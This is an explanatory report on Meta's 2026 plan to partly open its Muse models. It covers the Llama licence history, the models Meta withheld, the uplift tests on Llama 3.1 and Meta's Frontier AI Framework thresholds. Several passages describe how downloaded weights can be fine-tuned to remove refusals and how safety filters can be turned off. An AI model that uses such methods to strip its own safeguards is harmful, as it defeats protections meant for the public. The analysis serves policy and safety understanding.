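# Meta's April 2026 Plan for Partly Open AI Models: Safety Review and What Was Withheld

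## What was reported in April 2026, and the terms needed to read it

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also builds large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. From 2023 to 2025 it published the weights of its Llama models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. In April 2026 Meta moved to a new series called Muse and did not publish the first model's weights, while news reports described a plan to partly open later versions after a safety check. Later that year it released Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open for download but kept another model, Muse Wonder, closed. These choices matter for safety largely because a developer can publish weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards.

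A short Axios report, *Scoop: Meta to open source versions of its next AI models*, made the plan public on 6 April 2026. According to Axios, Meta was about to release the first models built under its AI chief, Alexandr Wang. Wang had joined the year before as part of a $15 billion deal with Scale AI, the firm he ran. Meta planned to "eventually" offer versions of the new models under an open-source licence. It wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and, before releasing the open versions, to ensure that they added no "new levels of safety risk". Some of the largest new models would stay entirely proprietary.

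Axios attributed these conditions to unnamed sources. It did not identify the pieces or name the licence. It also did not report who would check the models (Meta's own staff, outside testers or both), what test they would use, what result would block a release, or when any of this would happen.

The phrase about risk is also ambiguous, because Axios gave no baseline for "new". It could refer to marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that from existing tools and models. A very capable model might then pass simply because equally capable ones were already available for download. The baseline could also be Meta's own Llama models, or the same Muse model running on Meta's servers. The last comparison would probably be the hardest test to pass, since Meta can monitor and restrict use on its servers.

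Axios also mentioned the withheld pieces and the safety check in the same sentence, but did not present either as the reason for the other. The only motive it offered for keeping anything closed, in its own commentary, was that the biggest models may provide a competitive edge.

### Details that later reports added

Other outlets soon repeated the story, and some added specifics that Axios had not given. SiliconANGLE's *Meta developing open-source versions of upcoming AI models* (2026), published the same evening, acknowledged that nobody outside Meta knew what the company would leave out. Llama 4 Maverick, which SiliconANGLE called Meta's best open model, has a "mixture of experts" design, in which 128 smaller networks specialise in different tasks. SiliconANGLE suggested that the open versions might lack some of those networks, or that Meta might shrink the models or skip some training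 steps. It also inferred that the new language model would be good at writing cybersecurity code, since safety was supposedly one reason for the omissions.

Techzine repeated these guesses with less hedging, stating as fact that Meta was already "exercising extra caution" over cybersecurity in public releases. It also credited Axios with the code names Avocado and Mango, which SiliconANGLE had added as background. heise online's *Meta: New AI models to be partly open-source* said Meta would open a significant portion of its source code and hold back the rest for security reasons. Axios had not mentioned source code or given that reason.

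The Decoder's *Meta plans to open-source parts of its new AI models* dropped the "some" from "some of its largest" models. It also presented withholding components as a break with Llama, which is wrong because Meta never released Llama's training code.

Axios may have edited its report after publication, because SiliconANGLE quoted a phrase about wide distribution that does not quite match the current Axios text. But an edit would not support the details about expert networks and cybersecurity code, because SiliconANGLE presented both as its own reasoning. Neither detail traces back to Meta or to Axios' sources, so a reader can disregard them.

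### The parts of a release

"Some pieces" could refer to any of several parts of a release. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting known as the Columbia Convening, divides a model into datasets, code, weights and architecture, and treats the wider system around the model separately. A developer can share or withhold each of these independently.

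An outsider who has a model's weights can run it on private hardware, study its internals and fine-tune it, rather than only send requests to the developer's service. Fine-tuning means training the model further to add skills or, sometimes, to weaken its refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, says that a developer that releases weights can no longer observe how people use the model or trace misuse to a source, and that its fixes take effect only if downstream users install them. It adds that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the weights are much more useful to a well-funded group than to a hobbyist.

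"The weights" can also mean several things. The Columbia list includes the base weights from the first phase of training, checkpoints saved during training, weights adapted to particular tasks, and compressed weights. Axios's reference to "versions" of the new models could have meant any of these.

A model's architecture is its network's layers, their sizes and how they connect. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as parameters that overlay the architecture to produce an output. Without the architecture, the weights are a long list of numbers with no instructions for using them. Inference code is the software that implements the architecture, taking in a request and computing the model's response. A competent engineer who had the weights and a full description of the architecture could write a replacement,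 so withholding inference code mostly delays outsiders. Outsiders could hardly use a release without the architecture, so it is unlikely to be among the pieces Meta keeps proprietary.

Training code is a more plausible one. Under *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a proposed standard for complete releases, training code includes the code that builds the model, the training loop, the selection of settings and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). An outsider who lacks it can't repeat the developer's process or find the stage at which a flaw entered, but can still fine-tune the finished model with other software. In its article on open weights, the Open Source Initiative calls such fine-tuning superficial compared with what full access permits. That is fair as a comment on research, but it understates the safety issue, since Tse and colleagues cite work in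 which malicious fine-tuning alone enabled dangerous uses.

Much of a model's knowledge comes from its training data. Without the data or a good description of it, outsiders cannot rebuild the model, and they have trouble checking whether a weakness or bias came from the data. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists intellectual property, consent and privacy among developers' reasons for withholding data. Another reason is that some data is expensive to make. Meta's technical post *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company worked with over 1,000 physicians to curate health training data for the first Muse model.

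Safety classifiers are separate programs, often smaller models, that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Meta has released one, Llama Guard, and Meta (2024) told the US government that such safeguards increase safety "at the system level" when developers combine them with its models. Someone who downloads the weights without a classifier has only the refusals the model learned in training, and would have to build a filter or use someone else's. Anyone who downloads both can turn the filter off. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.0, an image generator whose safety filter was easy to disable. Its developer, Stability AI, later chose to remove inappropriate content from the training data instead. Withholding a classifier therefore makes extra work for careful users without restraining malicious ones.

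The last part is tools and orchestration. A model may call a search engine or a code interpreter, or a controlling program may run several copies of it at once and combine their work. Muse Spark, the first Muse model, has a setting called Contemplating mode, in which multiple agents reason in parallel. Meta says it significantly improves results on difficult tasks. Someone who had the weights but not this software would have the same underlying model but get weaker results, at least until they wrote their own orchestration, which skilled programmers can do. They could not recreate features that draw on Meta's private data about its users. Withholding tools and orchestration would perhaps bring a company more commercial benefit, and make the release less useful by a smaller amount, than withholding anything else on the list, though no report has established that Meta had this in mind.

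### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

A hosted model is one that people can use only through its developer's app or API (a connection for other companies' software), while the developer keeps the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that such a service may alter the request, use more than one model and edit the answer, all hidden from the user. Outsiders can therefore test only the service as a whole and can't tell which part produced the result.

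An open-weight model is a model whose weights anyone may download, even if the licence has restrictions or the developer withholds everything else. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* uses a slightly stricter definition, which also requires a full description of the architecture, enough code to run the model, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. The difference is small in practice, because weights that nobody can run are of little use.

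Open-source AI must meet a much stricter standard. Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not always require the raw data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the organisation wanted open-source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where the law often prevents developers from sharing records. When volunteers tried out the definition, the Pythia and OLMo model families met it but Llama 2 did not.

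Journalists and companies often call all downloadable models "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends "open-weight" for most of them, and cites Llama as a model that does not qualify as open source because of both its restrictive licence conditions and its missing training code.

Meta could withhold some pieces and still release an open-source model in the strict sense, because the Initiative applies its requirements to a model on its own as well as to a whole system. A developer could keep its classifiers and agent software private, provided that it released the training code and data information with the weights. If it withheld the training code, the model would be only open-weight, even under a licence that the Initiative approves. Axios' phrase "open source license" describes only the terms attached to whatever Meta releases.

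A licence also restricts people differently from a withheld component, because it sets conditions on something the user already has. It can forbid weapons work or require large companies to ask permission, and a law-abiding company will probably comply, but the weights work just as well for someone who ignores it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers often have limited means of enforcing such terms, and uses one of Meta's own open-weight models as its example. The Open Source Initiative also regards it as unsettled whether copyright covers model weights.

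Withholding a component constrains everyone outside the company equally, whatever their intentions, until someone steals it or builds a substitute. The developer can also publish it later. The choice of what to withhold therefore matters for a safety review. Withholding would reduce risk if Meta kept back something that a dangerous use requires and that outsiders would struggle to rebuild. Keeping back training code or a shopping feature would protect Meta's business but leave the risk from the weights about the same.

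### Muse Spark, two days later

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a hosted model. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) identified it as the model code-named Avocado. People could use it for free in the Meta AI app and on the meta.ai website, but Meta limited API access to a private preview for selected partners. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described it as a closed model whose design and code Meta would not make public. Fortune (2026) judged it "even more proprietary" than rivals' paid models, which is a reasonable description because most outside developers could not yet build on it.

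Statements that day about future open-source releases varied in strength. Meta wrote in its newsroom announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), that "we hope to open-source future versions of the model". Wang spoke of "plans to open-source future versions" in a statement that crypto.news carried. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on the social network Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Axios made the strongest claim, reporting that Meta "plans to release a version of Muse Spark" under an open-source licence. It cited its own earlier story, which had not named Muse Spark.

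The company's written commitment was thus only a hope, with no date, and it covered only future versions. The announcement did not mention proprietary pieces or make openness conditional on a safety check, so those two parts of the plan still came only from Axios' sources. In its technical post, Meta did judge Muse Spark, the model it had just launched, to be within safe margins "given its deployment context". That context was a service running on Meta's own machines with Meta's guardrails, so the judgement does not apply to a copy of the weights on someone else's computer.

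## What the Llama licences allowed and what Meta held back, 2023 to 2025

Meta rewrote its licence with almost every generation of Llama. Between 2023 and 2025 it began to let companies sell products built on the models and train other models on their outputs. It also added naming rules, more banned uses and an exclusion for much of the European Union. None of these licences met the Open Source Initiative's standard for open source. Meta also tested models for dangerous uses before release, and it withheld several models or abilities because of possible misuse or unfinished testing. The conditions that Axios reported in April 2026 were therefore not entirely new.

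### LLaMA 1 and the leak

Meta announced the first Llama model, then spelled LLaMA, on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (roughly, its number of weights). According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would license the model only for non-commercial research and approve applicants case by case to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

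Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* barred commercial use of the software, anything derived from it and "any data produced by the Software". Even researchers could not use LLaMA for military, nuclear, surveillance or biometric purposes, or remove any restriction Meta had built in. Meta could end the licence at any time by giving notice.

These controls held for about a week. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that a member of the forum 4chan had posted a file that let anyone download the model. Meta's power to end the licence was little use against people who downloaded the model without accepting it. Meta did not deny the leak, but it defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a copy on copyright grounds.

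### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and no longer tried to choose who could use its model. Its *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) let almost anyone use, copy, modify and distribute the model for free, including in commercial products. Meta could no longer end the licence at will, but only if the user broke the terms, although a user who sued over intellectual property in Llama would also lose the licence.

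The largest technology companies, however, had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". This applied to any company that, together with its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release. Fortune (2023) worked out that the relevant month was June 2023 and described the clause as a move to lock out rivals, such as TikTok's owner ByteDance. That is a fair reading, because the clause counts the users of all a company's products, whether or not they involve AI, and has no obvious connection to misuse. Digital Watch's *Meta’s FAIR division defends open approach to AI models despite criticism* described the clause as a licence fee, but the licence text does not mention a fee.

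The clause also applies only to a company's user count on the release date. A company that passed 700 million users a year later would keep its rights to Llama 2 but would face the test again with the next version.

Meta let developers fine-tune Llama 2 but also barred them from using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model". This ruled out distillation, in which a developer trains a second, usually smaller, model on a stronger model's answers. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a help page for developers, describes the ban more broadly than the licence does, as covering any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise".

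Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, the date given in its licence (Meta, 2024). The licence kept the user threshold and the ban on improving other models, and added branding rules. Products that used the model had to display "Built with Meta Llama 3", and the name of any distributed model made with it had to begin with "Llama 3". The Llama 2 licence had only required distributors to pass on the licence and a short copyright notice.

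### Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024 in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) notes that Meta dropped Llama 3's ban on improving other language models. The model card, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists synthetic data generation and distillation among the uses the licence allows, but any distributed model trained on Llama's outputs must have a name that starts with "Llama".

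Developers have fewer duties when they train a model on Llama's outputs than when they release one that contains Llama. A developer who releases a fine-tuned Llama must supply the licence, display "Built with Llama" and follow the naming rule. According to Meta, a developer who uses the 405-billion-parameter model to write training data for an unrelated model only has to follow the naming rule. People who download the unrelated model would apparently not receive Llama's licence or its rules on use, even though the model may have learned some of Llama's skills.

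Those rules are in an acceptable use policy that forms part of the licence. The Llama 3.1 version forbids, among other things:

- violence, terrorism and the exploitation of children;
- malicious code;
- military and nuclear uses, and weapons development;
- fraud, disinformation and passing off the model's outputs as human work;
- the operation of critical infrastructure.

Some of these bans also cover lawful and useful work. Meta gives the example of an electricity company that wants help managing a city's grid, and confirms that the policy prohibits this use. On the same page, Meta acknowledges that it cannot see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless the user shares or publishes them. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on people noticing violations and reporting them to an email address Meta provides.

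Llama 3.2, released on 25 September 2024, included the first Llama models that accepted images as well as text. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) barely changed the main terms. The important changes were in the acceptable use policy, which Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* reproduces in full. Meta added a ban on intentionally removing "usage restrictions or other safety measures". LLaMA 1's licence had contained a similar rule, but the Llama 3.1 policy had none. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 to remove its refusals therefore did not seem to break the policy unless the person used the result for something it prohibited. Meta also added references to American laws on biological and chemical weapons.

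The other addition was a geographic restriction on multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of input, such as text and images. People domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there received no rights to these models, but they could still be end users of products that contained one. Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch* attributed the exclusion to concerns about the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Meta had likewise told Axios that July that it was keeping multimodal models out of the EU because the European regulatory environment was unpredictable. The exclusion was a legal precaution, and Meta did not claim that the models were too dangerous to release in the EU.

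### Llama 4

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), effective from 5 April 2025, kept the same commercial terms, naming rules and user threshold. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeated the EU exclusion almost word for word, but its effect was now much larger. Llama 3.2 had included two small text-only models that EU companies could use. Both of the Llama 4 models that Meta released, Scout and Maverick, accept images, so an EU company had no licence for either. Using Maverick only for text would not help, since the exclusion depends on the type of model and not on what the user does with it. (Meta previewed a larger model, Behemoth, but did not release it.)

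The main differences between the versions were as follows.

| Version | Commercial use | Training other models on outputs | Naming and display | Companies based in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1, February 2023 | No | Non-commercial research only | Copyright notice | Same terms as others |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Yes, with the 700-million-user clause | No | Copyright notice | Same terms as others |
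| Llama 3, April 2024 | Same as Llama 2 | No | "Built with Meta Llama 3"; model names start with "Llama 3" | Same terms as others |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Same as Llama 2 | Yes | "Built with Llama"; model names start with "Llama" | Same terms as others |
| Llama 3.2, September 2024 | Same as Llama 2 | Yes | Same as Llama 3.1 | No rights to the multimodal models |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Same as Llama 2 | Yes | Same as Llama 3.1 | No rights to Scout or Maverick |

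### A start-up, a large platform and an EU company

Suppose three companies each want to fine-tune a Llama model for customer service and sell the result. The first is a start-up in Toronto with 20,000 users, the second a social network in Asia with a billion monthly users, and the third a software firm in Munich with 2 million.

Under the Llama 3.1 licence, the start-up can go ahead once it accepts the terms, with no need to contact Meta further. It must give its customers a copy of the licence, display "Built with Llama" prominently, start its model's name with "Llama" and follow the acceptable use policy. If it distributes the weights, it must also include the copyright notice. It owns the changes it makes to the model. The Llama 4 licence would give it the same rights and duties.

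The social network has no rights to Llama 3.1 until Meta grants it a licence. Llama 3.1 was released on 23 July 2024, so the user count is for June 2024. For Llama 4, it is for March 2025. A company that receives Llama inside another licensee's finished product is exempt, so the network could probably buy a customer service tool built on Llama. But the exemption would not obviously let it extract the model, fine-tune it and sell the result.

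Under Llama 3.1, which handles only text and has no EU exclusion, the Munich firm has the same rights as the Toronto start-up. Under Llama 4, it may not fine-tune or distribute the model. It could stay with an older text model or become an end user of another company's Llama 4 product. Meta would allow the Toronto start-up to sell such a product in Germany, because the exclusion depends on where the developer is based. Under the same guidance, a subsidiary of the Munich firm outside the EU could build on Llama 4, as long as the German parent took no part in development or distribution.

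### Why the Open Source Initiative rejected the label

Meta promoted these models as open source from Llama 2 onwards. The Open Source Initiative objected almost immediately. *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* relied on the organisation's long-standing definition for software, which bars licences from discriminating against persons or groups (its fifth point) or against fields of endeavour (its sixth). The 700-million-user clause fails the fifth point and the acceptable use policy fails the sixth.

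The Initiative did not dispute that Meta might want to restrict competitors, but said that a licence which does so is no longer open source. It also objected to the banned uses, arguing that nobody can know in advance where a technology will be valuable. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used free operating system, ended up in medical devices and rockets because its licence did not restrict the field of use. Llama's policy rules out work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure, some of which could benefit society. The Initiative objected even to requiring users to obey the law, because laws conflict between countries and are sometimes unjust.

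Its follow-up, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, made the same case against the Llama 3 series and accused Meta of "open washing", or passing off restricted products as open. It also criticised the licence for barring anyone in the EU from using the model, but the exclusion covers only the multimodal models and exempts end users of products that include them.

Meta's best-known reply came in October 2024, when the Open Source Initiative published its separate definition for AI. According to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024), a Meta spokesperson told The Verge that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions did not capture the complexity of current models. In 2023, Joelle Pineau, then head of Meta's AI research division, had taken a different line, which Digital Watch summarised as seeing the licence as a necessary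 balance between sharing knowledge and business interests.

Pineau's answer is the stronger of the two because she concedes that there are restrictions and explains them. The spokesperson's point has some force against the new AI definition, which requires information about training data and was controversial among open-source developers too. But it does not answer the original objection, which the Initiative could make using only its rules for ordinary software. A clause requiring the biggest companies to ask permission would break those rules for any product.

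Meta later became more careful with the term "open source", at least at times. Euronews reported in April 2025 that the company had called Llama 4 "open weight" and not open source, in a report carried on the Open Source Initiative's *Euro News* page. Meta's developer help page gives no direct answer on whether Llama is open source, and calls the terms "a bespoke commercial license".

The dispute matters for the April 2026 plan because an open-source licence in the Initiative's sense cannot forbid any use, including weapons development. If Meta had released Muse models under one, as Axios' wording implied, it would have given up even the legal restrictions it had placed on Llama. (It later wrote a Muse Model License of its own for Muse Spark Open.)

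Between 2023 and 2025 Meta also disclosed less and less about its training data, even as its licences became more generous to businesses. For LLaMA 1 it named its sources, which included Wikipedia, books, academic papers, GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, according to Vice. In the Llama 3.1 model card, it described the data only as about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) from "publicly available sources". According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Llama 4's data also included licensed material, public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta AI.

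### Models and abilities that Meta held back

Voicebox, which Meta announced in June 2023, generates speech and can imitate a speaking style from a sample of about two seconds. Meta published a research paper and audio examples but withheld the model and code, citing the risk of misuse. A convincing copy of someone's voice is useful for fraud, and anyone who downloaded the tool could make one without developing it further. Meta also described a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real recordings.

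A month later Meta released Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters but held back the 34-billion version. In their research paper, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta reported results for all four sizes and wrote that the company was delaying the 34-billion version because it had not had enough time to red-team it. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful responses.

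The delay was probably not about dangerous capabilities, because Meta released the larger 70-billion model the same day. Meta never released the general 34-billion model, but in August 2023 it also released Code Llama, a set of programming models that included a 34-billion version built on the same base. The episode shows that unfinished safety testing could stop a release at Meta as early as 2023, but it is weaker evidence that Meta would have held back its best model for the same reason.

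Chameleon is the closest precedent for keeping "some pieces" proprietary. It converts images into tokens and processes them in the same network as words, so one model can read and produce both text and pictures. In June 2024, Meta released versions with 7 and 34 billion parameters under a research licence, but they accepted images and generated only text. Meta said that risks remained despite the steps it had taken, and that it was not releasing the image generation model at that time.

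In July 2024 a team including Ethan Chern, from a university laboratory in Shanghai, released Anole, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that could generate images again. The team trained it on about 6,000 images and adjusted fewer than 40 million parameters, well under 1 per cent of the total. They did not need Meta's withheld version, because the published weights still contained most of what the network needed to make pictures. The images were not necessarily as good as those from Meta's own version. Switching off image generation in the public model had prevented it for only a few weeks, whereas Meta kept Voicebox's weights to itself.

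Meta announced each of these decisions in a sentence or two, without a published threshold that would have let outsiders predict them.

### The tests on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's most thorough safety review in this period covered the largest Llama 3.1 model. The model card lists the tests but not their results. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the accompanying research paper, reported the results in July 2024. Several of the tests were uplift tests, which measure how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it.

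To assess the risk from chemical and biological weapons, Meta put participants in teams of two and gave them six hours to write a fictitious plan for an attack. Some teams had no formal training in relevant fields, and others had a moderate amount. The control teams could use the internet, while the others also had a Llama 3 model with web search, code execution and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored how each plan handled acquiring, producing, weaponising and delivering an agent, using criteria such as scientific accuracy, detail and chance of success.

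The teams with Llama did not score significantly better than teams without it, either overall or when the results were split by model (70 or 405 billion parameters) or by type of scenario (chemical or biological). Meta concluded that releasing the models had a low risk of adding to the danger from chemical or biological weapons.

The first cyber test involved 62 Meta employees, of whom 31 were experts in offensive security and 31 were novices. Each attempted one simulated hacking challenge with only the internet, then a second of similar difficulty with the internet and the 405-billion-parameter model. Neither group did significantly better with the model. People often get better at a task the second time, so the order of the challenges would, if anything, have made the model look more helpful than it was. But with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

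In a second cyber test, the models worked without a human, issuing their own commands from one virtual machine to attack another with known weaknesses. Meta designed the test to imitate the phases of a ransomware attack, and ran it 23 times with the 405-billion-parameter model and 20 times with the 70-billion-parameter model. Both were good at mapping the network and moderately good at spotting vulnerabilities, but never exploited one. In a third test, on targeted phishing, the models tried to persuade simulated victims, and another language model judged 14 per cent of the larger model's attempts successful and 24 per cent of the smaller one's. Those figures are hard to translate into risk because neither the victims nor the judge were people.

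The tests were reasonably serious for their time, and giving the weapons teams search tools and papers was a sensible way to avoid underestimating the model. But two gaps matter for open weights. The paper does not report how many teams took part in the weapons study, although it mentions a statistical check that the sample was large enough. It also does not describe repeating the study with a copy of the model fine-tuned to remove its refusals. A malicious user of the public weights could make such a copy, so testing only the standard model may have understated what release would allow.

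Meta measured marginal risk by comparing people who had Llama with people who had the internet. If the unnamed sources in April 2026 meant the same thing by no "new levels of safety risk", Meta had already run a version of that check two years earlier. The findings do not carry over to Muse, because they apply only to the much weaker models of 2024.

### Zuckerberg's case for openness in July 2024

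On the day Llama 3.1 came out, Mark Zuckerberg published a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Much of it made a business case for openness. He argued that developers could adapt the models, keep their data private and avoid depending on a single supplier. Meta would avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's rules for mobile apps. He said releasing Llama would cost Meta little because the company did not make its money by selling access to models. He also made a political argument, quoted in Fortune (2025), that openness would keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies".

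He argued that open-source AI "will be safer than the alternatives" (quoted in LWN, 2024). His argument distinguished between unintentional and intentional harm.

He wrote that unintentional harm includes most of what people worry about, from bad effects on billions of users to most of the catastrophic science fiction scenarios. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* quotes his view that open systems should be "significantly safer" against this kind of harm because they are more transparent. This is plausible for flaws that outsiders can find by studying the weights, but less convincing for flaws that come from training data Meta did not share. Finding a flaw also does not repair the copies people have already downloaded.

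Zuckerberg proposed judging intentional misuse against the same baseline as the uplift tests: whether a model enabled more harm than information people could quickly find with a search engine. He expected that if everyone had access to similar generations of models, governments and large institutions could hold off small malicious groups because they had more computing power. He thought hostile states would probably steal the weights of closed models anyway, so withholding them would mainly disadvantage smaller companies, universities and allies.

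The argument about computing power is strongest where defenders can use AI at scale, for example to filter spam or find software bugs before attackers do. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because extra computing power does little to protect people from a pathogen that has been released. Zuckerberg's argument about theft is more persuasive, and the LLaMA 1 leak supports it to some extent. But a stolen model reaches fewer people than one that anyone can download, and a company can improve its security.

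The letter committed Meta to open-source AI in general terms, but not to releasing every future model. Three months earlier, Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that Meta would not open-source a model if its capabilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible.

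## How the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 decided on release

Meta first published rules for withholding a model on 3 February 2025, in its Frontier AI Framework. It had promised such rules in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Under the framework, Meta would not release a model that gave people significant help towards a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack. It would stop developing a model that made such an attack possible if it could not reduce the risk. But Meta measured a model's danger against what people could already do with other tools, including other AI models, so a model could become eligible for release because a competitor had released a similar one.

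In version 1.1, Meta (2025) still calls the framework "the first iteration", so the new number probably does not mark a change of policy. The framework covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, although the glossary narrows this to models that exceed them. On the narrower reading, a Meta model that trailed its rivals would fall outside the framework.

### From outcomes to threat scenarios

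Most AI companies' safety frameworks set limits on capabilities, such as the ability to guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, says that capabilities are easier to measure than risk. Meta instead started with a catastrophic outcome, then wrote one or more threat scenarios describing how a certain kind of attacker might use a model to cause it. For each scenario, Meta identified the "enabling capabilities" a model would need and tested for those first. It argued that the disasters worth preventing change more slowly than technology, and that a capability alone is a poor sign of danger because it may also have good uses.

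Six outcomes met the framework's four criteria. Meta had to be able to trace a plausible path to the outcome and simulate part of that path. The harm had to be devastating and large in scale. It also had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill. Finally, the effects had to be immediate or impossible to remedy.

| Outcome | What an attacker would achieve with the model |
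|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human work, cheaply or quickly |
| Cyber 2 | Find and exploit critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them |
| Cyber 3 | Run long scams automatically, from grooming victims to moving the money, and cause widespread economic damage |
| CB 1 | Spread known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill |
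| CB 2 | Help highly skilled groups produce high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known agents |
| CB 3 | Help highly skilled groups develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities |

For Cyber 1, Meta's example of an enabling capability was solving complex "capture the flag" challenges (hacking puzzles with a hidden target) at a professional level. For CB 1, the examples included graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and the ability to summarise technical material for non-experts. Meta kept the detailed steps of each scenario private while it considered how to balance transparency and security. That is sensible, since the steps could help an attacker, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the tests match the scenarios.

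All six outcomes involve people misusing a model. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, criticised Meta that week for ignoring how AI agents might lead to catastrophe. Meta mentioned deception and automated AI research, but only as things that might distort a test or strengthen a model's other capabilities. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced this framework in April 2026, added loss of control as a third area of risk.

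### The three thresholds

After testing, Meta would assign the model to one of three risk thresholds. Their definitions depend on uplift, which is the help a model gives someone with a harmful task. Meta had tried to measure uplift in Llama 3.1.

| Threshold | Meta's definition | Development | Access | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model "would not provide significant uplift towards execution of a threat scenario" | Continues | Depends on the release plan | Allowed, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the release plan |
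| High | It "provides significant uplift" but does not enable any full scenario | Continues while Meta tries to reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team | Not allowed |
| Critical | It "would uniquely enable the execution of at least one of the threat scenarios", and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stops | A small number of experts | Not allowed |

Meta promised to protect models at both upper levels against hacking and theft. For critical models, it promised this only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so cost could limit the security of the most dangerous models.

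None of the thresholds is numerical. Meta wrote in a footnote that the science of evaluation could not yet measure uplift definitively, and that senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment. This was a fair description of the science, but it leaves Meta's leaders to decide what counts as "significant" uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, gave Meta 10 per cent on its standards for safeguards against misuse. Meta had promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining what safeguards must achieve to get there.

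The rating also depends on how Meta plans to release the model, because Meta would assess the residual risk (the risk left after it applies safeguards) for that form of release. Meta could therefore find it safe enough to host a model but too dangerous to publish the same model's weights.

### A hypothetical coding model

Suppose Meta plans to train a model that writes code exceptionally well and to publish its weights. Before training, Meta would choose a reference class of comparable models to guide its tests. If it expected the new model to be much more capable than those models, it would also look for risks the framework did not yet cover, with outside experts where relevant.

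Meta would then test an early checkpoint for the capabilities behind Cyber 1. If the model did badly on hacking challenges, Meta would continue training and watch how it developed. If a later checkpoint solved them as well as a professional, Meta would move on to a fuller simulation of an attack on a corporate network and give the model the kinds of tools and supporting software that real attackers could obtain.

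In this simulation, the model completes most of the task but needs a human to finish. People who use it do far better than people with existing tools. Meta would rate it high, keep it within a core research team and try to reduce the risk, perhaps by training the model to refuse hacking requests and adding a filter that blocks them. On Meta's own servers, those safeguards could reduce the risk to moderate, and a leadership team could then approve a hosted version. The safeguards would be less effective if Meta published the weights, because users could remove the filter and train away the refusals. The open version might well remain rated high.

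If the model completed the attack alone, and no other tool could do so, Meta would pause development. It would look for safeguards and check whether anything else still prevented the catastrophe, since each threat scenario covers only an essential part of the path to it. If Meta found another barrier, it would write a new scenario for that barrier, update the framework and test the model again, and the model's risk rating could drop to high. If it found none, development would stay on hold until Meta had adequate safeguards.

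This procedure has a reasonable purpose, because breaking into one simulated network falls short of a catastrophe. But it also lets Meta revise the rules while a model it wants to use is on hold, and Meta did not commit to seeking outside approval for the revision.

### Marginal risk and the word "uniquely"

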